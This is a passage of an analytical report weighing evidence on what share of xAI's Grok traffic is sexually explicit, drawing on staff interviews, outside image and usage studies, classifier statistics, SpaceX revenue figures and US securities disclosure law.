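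xAI laid off 500 workers that same month, including people in data annotation, who label the material that models learn from. Some interviewees may therefore have been angry with the company. Others still worked there, however, and one had quit over the amount of upsetting material, so resentment about layoffs can't explain all of the accounts.

In February 2026 Field interviewed two former employees. One said that colleagues were disillusioned with the NSFW focus and troubled by xAI's disregard for safety. He attributed the turn to such content partly to the company letting its safety team go, which left little review beyond "basic filters" for things like CSAM. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and complained that xAI only copied its rivals. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* presents the second man as backing up the first, but he backed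 up only the complaint about safety, not the account of disillusion with explicit content.

The first man was also describing what xAI chose to work on rather than what people used, and a company can put half its effort into a feature that a tenth of its users want. Siddiqui and colleagues heard about the same change of direction from a larger group of former staff, so there is good evidence that xAI turned towards sexual material, but not of how this affected traffic.

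No one quoted in these accounts says what share of Grok's traffic is explicit. We would expect much the same testimony whether the share were 25% or 70%, because in either case staff on Project Rabbit would have spent their days on sexual audio and engineers would have resented the focus on NSFW content. A share of 1% or 2% would fit less well, because explicit requests would then hardly have been common enough to redirect a voice project. The interviews therefore support the claim that a lot of Grok's traffic is explicit, but we can't use them to distinguish a quarter from a half or more.

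The June article may not be fully independent of the earlier interviews either, because Kay may have spoken to some of the same people. She worked at Business Insider before joining The Information, according to her staff profile beside The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*.

### How xAI could measure the share

xAI could replace the estimate with a measurement in a few days. Staff would start by drawing requests at random from the company's logs, giving every request the same chance of selection whether it came through the app, the website, X or a developer's software. The sample should cover at least a month. Kay and Wayt's article appeared about a week after xAI launched an upgraded video model, and people trying out a new video tool could raise the explicit share for a while.

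A classifier would then label each request as NSFW or not. To find out how often it errs, people would label some of the same requests by hand, without seeing the classifier's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels would give the classifier's sensitivity, which is the proportion of NSFW requests that it flags, and its specificity, which is the proportion of other requests that it does not flag.

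The flagged requests are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

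Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If the classifier flags 60% of requests, the true share is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, so the correction makes little difference. If it flags 12%, the true share is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. Of 1,000 requests, 25 would then be NSFW, and the classifier would catch 22 or 23 of them. It would also flag about 97 of the 975 ordinary requests, so roughly four in five flags would be mistakes.

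| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 60% flagged | True share if 12% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 71.4% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 64.7% | 8.2% |
| 95% | 80% | 53.3% | Below zero, so one of the inputs must be wrong |

Even a mediocre classifier can show whether most requests are explicit if its sensitivity and specificity are about equal. Its errors then move the flagged share towards one half but never past it. When both are 90%, the true share is 1.25 times as far from one half as the flagged share.

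When a filter's false-positive and false-negative rates differ, it can flag more than half of requests even if the true share is below half. A company that builds a filter to block dangerous material will often accept many false alarms to miss very little. If a filter with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% flags 55% of requests, the true share is about 47%. If the two employees had seen a raw count from a filter like that, they could in good faith have reported that NSFW requests were a majority when they were not.

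Sampling adds some random error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* requests, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). With 1,000 requests and a share near one half, that is about 3 percentage points either way. Correcting for classifier error widens the margin, because the correction in the example divides by 0.80. A flagged share of 60% would then mean a true share between about 59% and 66%. Uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy would widen that range a little more.

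A random sample of a thousand requests gives the same margin of error whether Grok receives a million requests a month or 12 billion. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 9,600 requests.

A sample of a thousand is also small enough to label entirely by hand. At 20 seconds each, one person could label them all in under six hours, and there would be no classifier error to correct. A classifier becomes worthwhile when a company wants to track the share every day for each product. Either way, xAI would have to publish its definition of NSFW, because changing the definition can change the share by far more than three points.

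*Grok in the Wild* (2026) sampled part of Grok's traffic from outside xAI by counting public posts on X that called on Grok over three months and sorting the uses into categories. Grok answered only about 62% of those posts, so a count of its answers would give the wrong explicit share if Grok were more likely to ignore sexual prompts. Only 51% of the posts were in English, so a classifier that works well only in English could misjudge nearly half of them. This method can't cover private chats, companions or most use of Grok Imagine, where people are more likely to ask for something explicit. Companies that run other chatbots have published measurements of their private traffic, but xAI hasn't done so for Grok.

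### What the lawsuits have revealed

A court can make a company hand over figures that it might not otherwise publish. Several lawsuits over Grok's safeguards were under way by December 2026, but press accounts of them mention no internal figure for NSFW use that would confirm or contradict the estimate.

In one lawsuit, Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, alleges that the company blocked his efforts to make Grok safer, according to *Ex-Ingenieur reicht Klage ein* (2026). Kim made his allegations under his own name, unlike the employees who spoke to The Information, The Verge and Business Insider. But his reported complaint is about safety work and isn't direct evidence of how much of Grok's use was explicit.

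Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both complaints "draw heavily on news outlets' investigative reporting". If either state cited a majority figure, it would probably be repeating the June estimate.

New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to generating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state's press release doesn't date the warnings. They may point to witnesses or documents from inside xAI, but they concern what Grok could be made to produce, not what most people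 asked for. The state also alleges "dozens" of sexualised images of New Mexicans, but there is no total to compare that count with.

Better data may come out through the states' lawsuits. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial, and New Mexico is asking for $5,000. To count violations, the states will probably need xAI's records of what Grok generated. They also want the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which gives them a reason to ask how much explicit use earned.

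Even so, the records might not show what share of Grok's traffic is NSFW. The states need to count unlawful images, and xAI could supply those without revealing how much lawful pornography Grok made or its total number of requests. The companies could also settle first, or ask the judge to keep the figures sealed.

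## What outside measurements show

Nobody outside xAI has measured what share of Grok's traffic is NSFW. Researchers have mostly studied Grok's public posts on X, because those are what they can see. Around New Year 2026, roughly half of the images it posted were sexualised, though its public replies the previous autumn had mostly answered ordinary questions. Neither finding covers private use, which accounts for nearly all of Grok's images.

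### Images on X

Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. In the previous nine days, Grok had posted 311,762. The surge began after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. With help from AI, the Center found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images and estimated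 that three million were sexualised, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts to 190 a minute.

With a sample this large, random error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way. The figure for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children and extrapolated to an estimate of 23,338 over 11 days. Random error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture would widen it.

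The New York Times used a narrower definition, counting only sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, met this definition, an estimate it called conservative.

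*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users and used a Google model to identify those showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model put 53% of the images in that category, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. Women appeared in 81% of the minimal-attire images, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the Times figure, although the two studies used different models and somewhat different dates.

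The three studies have fairly similar results, but they measured milder material than the "pornographic images" in the June estimate. None of them reports how many images showed nudity or sex acts. That share was probably much lower, because AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes the material from Grok Imagine as "vastly more explicit" than what Grok posted on X.

The studies also can't show how many of the pictures were abusive. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the Center did not say how many images users had made without the consent of the people in them. Bouchaud's data suggest that making such images was common. In 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the user was replying to someone else's post, and frequent words in the image prompts included "her", "remove" and "bikini". But that percentage covers every kind of request, including questions about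 the news.

Bouchaud's report also allows a rough estimate of how many public requests to Grok were for sexualised pictures. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok, without filtering them by content, and a model found that at least a quarter asked for an image. Half of Grok's images on X were sexualised. If Grok fulfilled sexualised and other image requests at the same rate, about 13% of the posts asked for a picture of someone in minimal attire. The figure would be 21% if 40% of the posts had asked for images, so most public requests probably weren't for sexualised pictures.

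That calculation depends on which description of the 50,000 posts is correct. The later policy brief by AI Forensics describes them all as image prompts, which would put the share at about half. Bouchaud's original report is probably right, since it explains how the posts were collected and sorts them into questions, image requests and other messages.

By 13 and 14 January, after X had begun restricting the feature, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half two weeks earlier. Because the share changed so quickly, it is a poor guide to what people were doing in June.

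The images on X were also a tiny part of what Grok made. SpaceX's figure of about 10 billion images a month works out to roughly 3.7 billion in 11 days, while the Center's total was 4.6 million. Even at the height of the scandal, then, Grok publicly posted only about one in every 800 images it produced. These results don't measure how much of the rest was pornographic.

### Pages shared from Grok's website

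AI Forensics came closer to the private material when it analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Its policy brief reported that the "overwhelming majority" of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity, but gave no percentage. The content included deepfakes of political figures and depictions of people the researchers suspected were minors.

Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) dates the analysis to 19 January, five days after X announced its restrictions, and presents it as evidence that the restrictions hadn't stopped explicit use. AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. But the conversations may have been older than the analysis, and X's restrictions applied to Grok on X, while the most explicit material came from Grok Imagine.

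A bigger problem with using the result as evidence for the June estimate is that the sample may overrepresent pornography. AI Forensics doesn't explain in the brief how it found the conversations, but outsiders can normally see one only if a user has shared a link to it. People who make pornography may share more links than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, and forums devoted to explicit AI images make those links easier to find.

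If 20% of everything people make with Grok Imagine were explicit, and a researcher were 20 times as likely to come across an explicit item as a non-explicit one, explicit items would make up 83% of the researcher's sample. Without that bias, the same result would mean the true share was 83%. The 2,000 conversations are therefore consistent with explicit use being either a majority or a fairly small minority.

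### Grok's public replies

*Grok in the Wild*, the most careful study of ordinary Grok use, gives a very different impression. Researchers at the University of Washington and Rutgers collected 500 English-language conversations a day from X between 15 August and 17 November 2025, varying the number taken each hour to match how busy Grok was. They ended up with 41,735 interactions in which a user called on Grok and it replied.

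Four of the researchers read samples of 200 conversations over three weeks and drew up ten categories of use, plus one for anything else. They then used a Google model to sort the full set. Two of them had coded 100 conversations by hand, and the model's agreement with them was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for broad proportions, though the model sometimes misclassified arguments with Grok as requests for information.

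General information-seeking was the largest category, at 51% of interactions, followed by fact-checking at 21.7%. Users wanted Grok to support their side of an argument in 18.9% of interactions, and 12.4% were creative uses. The shares add up to more than 100% because an interaction could belong to more than one category. About 37% of the conversations were about politics.

None of the categories is for sexual content. Erotic stories and role-play would mostly have fallen under creative use, which also included recipes, emoji puzzles and parodies of politicians. Sexual requests could also fall under other categories. For example, the researchers saw users asking Grok for more information about performers in adult posts, which would count as a request for information. Still, sexual requests seem unlikely to have been anywhere near half of the total, since half were general questions and another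 fifth were fact-checks.

This doesn't refute the June estimate, because people who mention @grok post under their own account names, where friends, employers and strangers can read what they ask. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, but users can't know in advance how many people will see an exchange. Someone who wants an explicit story can easily use the private app instead.

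The interactions were also almost entirely text, with an image, GIF or video in only 0.1% of Grok's posts in the study. By the last week of December, at least a quarter of the posts in Bouchaud's collection were requests for images. The study ended about six weeks before that surge, so it covers a period when people used Grok on X for questions and arguments, before image editing became one of its main public uses.

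Public replies are also too few to change Grok's total much. The researchers counted an average of about 23,000 posts an hour that mentioned @grok, or nearly 17 million a month. If each of the roughly 12 billion images and videos Grok made per month in early 2026 took one request, and 60% of those requests were explicit, adding 17 million non-explicit posts would lower the explicit share only to 59.9%.

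Private questions matter more to the NSFW share. X users can also press a button on a post to have Grok explain it in a private chat, which the study didn't cover. No outside study has counted these chats or ordinary conversations in the Grok app, but they could run to billions of requests a month and would lower the share.

### Other chatbots

Usage studies of other chatbots show how strongly sexual use depends on what a service allows. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the company's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, puts about 70% of consumer use outside work and about 11% under "expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration or play. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that, in the same study, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were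 games or role-play.

The ChatGPT study has no separate category for sexual content, and an erotic story would probably count as writing. Even so, 0.4% is very low for a category that includes every text adventure and mock job interview. With 2.5 billion messages sent a day, 0.4% is 10 million messages a day.

The figures for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, are similar. The company's study, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

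We can't infer Grok's share from these numbers. ChatGPT and Claude refused most explicit requests when the companies collected the data, and people tend to stop asking for what they can't get. Those who wanted sexual role-play had reason to use a different service, so it could be absent from ChatGPT and still make up a high share of use elsewhere.

One option for users was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's filters. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and others access to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models. The researchers suggest that people use these models for role-play partly because the models are less constrained by content filters.

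Role-play covers much more than sex. Across all models on OpenRouter, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were tagged as role-playing games, and 15.4% were tagged as adult content. If the adult share of role-play was the same for open-weight models, adult content made up about 8% of all their tokens.

The true share could be much higher. OpenRouter classified a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, and its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Role-play prompts often begin by describing the characters and setting, so the classifier could easily have tagged a scene that became sexual later as a role-playing game. For open-weight models on OpenRouter, a sexual share anywhere from less than a tenth to nearly half would fit the data.

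Aubakirova and colleagues also give figures for xAI's models that seem at first to count against the reported internal analysis of the coding model. For most of the period from May to November 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens they handled on OpenRouter. Role-play became noticeable only in late November, when some consumer apps were offering an xAI model for free.

But the internal analysis counted requests, and programming requests are unusually long. On OpenRouter they routinely contained more than 20,000 tokens of input, because developers send whole files of code with their questions. If programming made up 80% of tokens at 20,000 per request, and everything else averaged 2,000, the other requests would be 71% of the total. A "significant proportion" of requests to the coding model could therefore be pornographic even if nearly all of its tokens were code. The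 OpenRouter data also end about seven months before the June article and leave out developers who buy access directly from xAI.

### Pornography on X itself

X is another possible comparison, since many people encounter Grok there and X allows consensual pornography. In October 2022, Reuters reported that an internal slide from Twitter, as X was then called, put adult content at 13% of the service. The slide didn't include the company's method for calculating the figure. More recently, NSFW material was reported to make up about a fifth of X's traffic.

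Both are well short of half, but people use X mainly to read what others have posted, while Grok generates content on request. Many websites already offer free pornography, but an image generator can make the specific picture someone has in mind, so it wouldn't be surprising if Grok Imagine had a much higher NSFW share than X.

### Which parts of Grok could be mostly NSFW

| Measurement | Unit | What counts | Share |
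|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 29 December to 8 January | Images Grok posted on X | Sexual poses, revealing clothing including swimwear, or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues, 1 to 7 January | Images Grok posted on X | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud, 25 December to 1 January | Images Grok posted on X | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics, 13 to 14 January | Images Grok posted on X | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
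| AI Forensics, January 2026 | 2,000 conversations with Grok | Nudity or sexual activity | "Overwhelming majority" |
| *Grok in the Wild*, August to November 2025 | Public English-language interactions on X | Creative use of any kind | 12.4% |
| OpenAI's study, 2025 | ChatGPT messages | Games or role-play | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's study, 2025 | Claude conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play | Below 0.1% |
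| Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025 | Tokens through open-weight models | Role-play, sexual or not | About 52% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025 | Role-play tokens, all models | Adult tag | 15.4% |
| Reuters, 2022 | Twitter, unit not given | Adult content | 13% |

The "well over half" claim is most believable for Grok Imagine, which allows more sexual content than its main rivals and can be used in private. The limited evidence from shared pages also shows overwhelmingly explicit content. But nobody has taken a random sample of Grok Imagine's output, and the evidence fits an explicit share of one-third about as well as three-quarters.

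It is also plausible that NSFW use makes up a majority of traffic to the companions, particularly if the count includes whole conversations that turn sexual at some point. The evidence is indirect. People use permissive models for a great deal of role-play, but only a minority of the role-play on OpenRouter was tagged as adult.

NSFW content is very unlikely to make up most of Grok's public replies on X outside a short episode like the one in January, and even then sexualised requests were probably a minority. Ordinary private chats have not been measured, but the ChatGPT figures and Grok's public replies both suggest that people mainly want information and help with everyday tasks.

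For Grok as a whole, the estimate is plausible as a share of requests, because Grok Imagine probably receives billions of requests a month, which could outnumber all the others. But the outside measurements don't make 60% any more likely than 40%, and they don't support the idea that most of Grok's users come for explicit material.

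## How much money explicit use could bring in, and what investors were told

The argument that explicit use gives xAI a commercial reason not to restrict it has four premises:

1. Much of Grok's use is explicit.
2. That use brings in revenue, or growth that xAI's managers value.
3. If xAI restricted explicit content, it would lose those users instead of moving them to other uses of Grok.
4. xAI gains more from the content than it loses through lawsuits, fines and damaged business.

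If all four are true, xAI has only a weak commercial reason to restrict explicit content.

The June estimate supports only the first premise, and the argument doesn't depend on explicit requests being a majority. Share of traffic is a poor guide to share of revenue. If explicit requests were only a tenth of the total but came from people who paid most of Grok's subscription fees, xAI would have good reason to keep them. Explicit requests could also be most of the traffic and earn almost nothing, if free users sent them. In March 2026, only 1.9 million of Grok's roughly 117 million users, less than 2%, paid for a Grok plan.

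### What the AI business earns

SpaceX reports Grok, X and its computing business as one AI segment. In its June filing, SpaceX reported that the segment had revenue of $3,201 million and an operating loss of $6,355 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2,469 million, so it spent about four dollars for every dollar it took in. Most of the spending went on research and development, which includes depreciation of the chips used to train Grok.

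Growth came mainly from subscriptions. Combined revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose $177 million in the first quarter from a year earlier, while advertising revenue fell $100 million. SpaceX attributes the fall to a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. Some advertisers may also have left because of the January scandal, but SpaceX doesn't list that as a cause.

Paying Grok subscribers rose from about 0.9 million in December to 1.9 million in March, while paying X subscribers rose from 4.1 million to 4.4 million. Grok's subscriptions more than doubled even though its users grew by less than a third. Demand for explicit images could explain some of that difference. Some of the increase may also come from people choosing a new basic plan, SuperGrok Lite, which SpaceX includes in the March count but doesn't list in the December count.

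Computing contracts have greatly changed the segment's accounts since the share sale. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reports that AI revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, including $1.6 billion from cloud agreements. One customer, which SpaceX called only "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of the whole company's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, so Customer B is probably Anthropic.

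AI revenue nearly tripled again in the third quarter. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. At the full rate, Anthropic's contract alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the total.

| Period | AI segment revenue | What drove the growth |
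|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3,201 million | Mostly subscriptions, with some growth in advertising and data licensing |
| First quarter of 2026 | $818 million | Subscriptions, partly offset by lower advertising |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2,560 million | Mostly cloud agreements |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7,560 million | Computing leases, Cursor, Grok and reported deals with AI companies |

None of these figures separates Grok from X. PitchBook, which researches private companies, complained in its *2026年二季度SpaceX更新* (2026) that the filing did not break down revenue from Grok subscriptions, X subscriptions and the programming interface, and called the AI segment "effectively a black box". The third-quarter report seems little better, since it did not identify the industries of SpaceX's customers, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*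 (2026). Any figure for revenue from explicit use therefore has to be estimated from subscriber counts and assumed prices.

### The most that Grok subscribers could be paying for explicit content

If Grok's 1.9 million subscribers pay between $10 and $30 a month, they pay a total of between $228 million and $684 million a year. xAI could lose no more than that in annual subscription fees, even if every subscriber signed up only for explicit content and would cancel without it.

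At the top of the range, explicit use could bring in $684 million, a fifth of what the AI segment earned in 2025. The Anthropic contract brings in that much in about 16 days.

The amount at stake must be lower than the ceiling, because some people pay for Grok to write code or answer questions. If half the subscription revenue came from people who paid mainly for explicit content, and half those people cancelled after a ban, xAI would lose between $57 million and $171 million a year.

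The assumed prices might be too low, but SpaceX's figures provide a check. If Grok accounted for the entire $177 million increase in quarterly subscription revenue, that would be $59 million a month. Grok averaged about 1.4 million subscribers that quarter, based on the midpoint of the December and March counts, so each would have paid about $42 a month. At that rate, 1.9 million subscribers would pay about $960 million a year, which is still less than a month of Anthropic's fees.

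This check covers expensive plans as well as cheap ones because it starts from money received. It assumes that Grok earned little from subscriptions in early 2025 and that X's subscription revenue didn't fall over the following year. The first assumption is reasonable, since SpaceX says almost all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X. X's subscription revenue probably rose, in which case the average Grok subscriber paid less than $42.

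The subscriber count is also old. SpaceX doesn't appear to have published a newer one, and Grok may have gained many subscribers since March. But in the second quarter, everything in the AI segment apart from the cloud agreements earned about $960 million, only about $140 million more than the whole segment earned in the first. If that increase came entirely from new Grok subscribers, there would be about 1.6 million of them at $30 a month, or 4.7 million at $10. Their fees would add around $570 million a year to the ceiling, which is a large addition, but it assumes no growth in X subscriptions, advertising or data licensing.

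xAI still has reason to care about the money, since even a company that earns $15 billion a year from one customer would rather not lose $500 million from others. But the comparison with Anthropic's contract shows that SpaceX doesn't depend on explicit content to pay for its AI business. The comparison also makes the content look like a less attractive risk, because fines, lawsuits or the loss of some large customers could plausibly cost more than the few hundred million dollars a year it might bring in.

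Anthropic's contract to pay SpaceX runs to 2029, but after the first three months either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and SpaceX found no replacement, Grok's subscribers would matter much more to SpaceX's revenue.

### What the ceiling leaves out

X subscribers are the largest group missing from the calculation. SpaceX lists access to its latest AI models among the benefits of subscribing, so some people may pay for X to use Grok. If the 4.4 million X subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, they would add $528 million a year, but most of them probably subscribe for other reasons, such as extra features on X itself. Adding the full $528 million to the $684 million gives about $1.2 billion a year, which is still slightly less than a month of Anthropic's contract.

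Another omission is the programming interface, where users reportedly asked the cheap coding model for pornography. The filing shows that this interface was bringing in very little. SpaceX's "AI solutions and infrastructure" category combines revenue from subscriptions, data licensing and access to Grok models through the interface. In 2025 the category grew by $465 million. Subscriptions supplied $365 million of the growth and data licensing $88 million, which leaves $12 million for everything else, including the interface.

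Since almost all of the segment's revenue in 2024 came from X, the interface probably earned at most a few tens of millions of dollars in 2025. The same subtraction for the first quarter of 2026 leaves growth of only $2 million over a year earlier. Even if half of the requests to the coding model were pornographic, they would hardly have affected SpaceX's revenue that quarter. The interface may have grown since then, particularly as SpaceX has bought Cursor, but probably not because of users looking for a cheap model.

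The effect on advertising revenue is harder to estimate. Sexualised images posted on X can attract viewers, who can be shown adverts, but they can also drive advertisers away. The segment's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which SpaceX blamed on the loss of X's advertising partners. Nobody outside the company can say whether explicit images have increased or reduced advertising revenue overall.

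The ceiling also measures revenue, not profit. The Anthropic contract gives an idea of what the computing behind Grok's videos is worth. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, along with storage and networking, or roughly $5.27 per chip per hour.

If 60% of the 2 billion videos that Grok Imagine produces each month are explicit, and each takes 32 seconds on one chip, the computing would be worth about $675 million a year at Anthropic's price. That is nearly as much as the highest estimate of revenue from all Grok subscriptions at $30 a month. The computing would be worth about $210 million at ten seconds per video and almost $1.3 billion at a minute. SpaceX hasn't published the real time per video, so any of these figures could be close.

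SpaceX loses that rent only if another customer would have taken the chips. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both its own models and its contracts. Running an otherwise idle chip costs little beyond the electricity. But SpaceX expects to sign more contracts like Anthropic's, and the third-quarter results suggest that it has found buyers. The more easily it can rent out its chips, the more rent it loses by letting a subscriber make hundreds of videos for $30 a month. Free users who make videos pay no subscription fee.

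So the second premise is right about revenue in the sense that some people surely pay for explicit content. That revenue is probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and heavy users could cost more to serve than they pay.

### Whether growth is worth more than the fees

xAI's managers could value explicit use even if it loses money, because it makes Grok look popular. SpaceX told investors that it manages the business for revenue and profit "rather than with the primary objective of growing or maintaining MAU levels", where MAU means monthly active users. This is some evidence against the growth half of the premise, but it is a statement to investors about priorities, and companies have good reason to tell investors that they care about profit. It also sits awkwardly with the Washington Post's finding that Musk championed "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI.

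The share sale gave SpaceX a reason to want impressive usage figures. At the expected price of $135 a share, the company's roughly 13 billion shares would be worth about $1.77 trillion. If Grok's usage figures raised that value by 0.1 per cent, existing shareholders would be about $1.8 billion richer on paper, more than twice the highest estimate of a year's subscription revenue at $30 a month. SpaceX was selling about $75 billion of new shares, so the same increase would bring in only about $75 million more in cash.

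There is no evidence that the usage figures moved the price by even that much. The calculation only shows that growth could be worth more to Musk and other large shareholders than the fees explicit users pay. SpaceX had also told investors that most of its value would come from AI, as The Next Web notes, so evidence of demand for its AI products mattered to the sale.

However, this motive depends on what investors believed about the usage. Ten billion images a month might impress an investor who thinks advertisers and film studios are making them, but that investor might pay less after learning that most were pornographic.

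### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX listed the number of images and videos that Grok Imagine produced among the achievements of its AI business. It did not say what share of those images and videos, or of Grok's use overall, was explicit.

In the section on risks, SpaceX warned investors that its "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice chat could produce "potentially explicit content" and non-consensual images. It described both modes as more candid or irreverent than its standard products. It said such content could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action, and a backlash from users or advertisers, and that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores for breaking content rules.

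SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that authorities in several countries were already investigating claims that people had used its products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. It listed proposed class actions over the same claims and an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data, and acknowledged that it had lost access to some markets in the past.

SpaceX came close to the incentive argument in one passage, where it warned that new laws could make it restrict or discontinue features, "including less constrained modes", and could reduce the number of new customers. Investors could infer that some people came for those modes, but not how many.

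Investors therefore knew that Grok could make explicit material, that people had abused it, and that regulators were investigating, but they didn't know how much lawful explicit use there was. US Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to delay SpaceX's initial public offering because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. Her reported objection was to the accounts in general, not to pornography.

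### Whether SpaceX had to disclose the share

American companies generally have to disclose a fact to investors only if it is material and either a rule requires disclosure or leaving it out would make something else they said misleading.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court said such a fact would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. A fact is not material merely because some investors would have liked to know it. For an event that might not happen, such as a ban on Spicy mode, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

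A half-truth is a statement that is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert. Telling them nothing would instead be a pure omission.

The Court decided in that case that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. But buyers in a public offering can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers half-truths in the registration statement and omissions of material facts that SEC rules required it to include. Under Section 11, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

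The best argument against SpaceX is that its image and video counts could have misled investors. SpaceX presented the counts as evidence of demand for its AI products, and an investor could reasonably have taken them as a sign of broad appeal. But if most of the output was pornographic, much of the demand was for material that regulators might restrict, app stores might refuse to carry and many business customers would avoid.

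An investor could make a similar argument about SpaceX's warning of "potentially explicit content". A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook and Google's parent company on the basis that it is misleading to describe something as a risk if it has already happened. If employees knew that most requests were explicit, the word "potentially" could have been misleading for the same reason.

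SEC rules also require a company to describe known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to materially affect its revenue. An investor could argue that Grok's reliance on explicit content was such an uncertainty if SpaceX's managers knew that subscriptions depended heavily on it while several governments were considering restrictions.

SpaceX could most simply answer that the money was too small to matter. The highest estimate of revenue from Grok subscriptions at $30 a month is $684 million, less than 4% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SEC staff accept 5% as a rough starting point for judging whether an accounting error is material, and courts have used that figure for other disclosures.

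However, the 5% figure is only a starting point, and the staff also consider whether the error concerns a part of the business the company has presented as especially important. In *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed investors in a public offering to sue over omissions that were small compared with the whole company, partly because the omissions concerned its best-known business. SpaceX put AI at the centre of its offering, and $684 million is 21% of what the AI segment earned in 2025.

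SpaceX could also argue that investors already knew about Grok's explicit content. Newspapers around the world had covered the January scandal, the filing named Spicy mode, and anyone could read what users posted on Grok forums. Information that is already public doesn't change the total mix of information much. This is a good reply to a claim that SpaceX hid the existence of explicit content, but a weaker reply to a claim about its scale, which neither the scandal nor the forums revealed.

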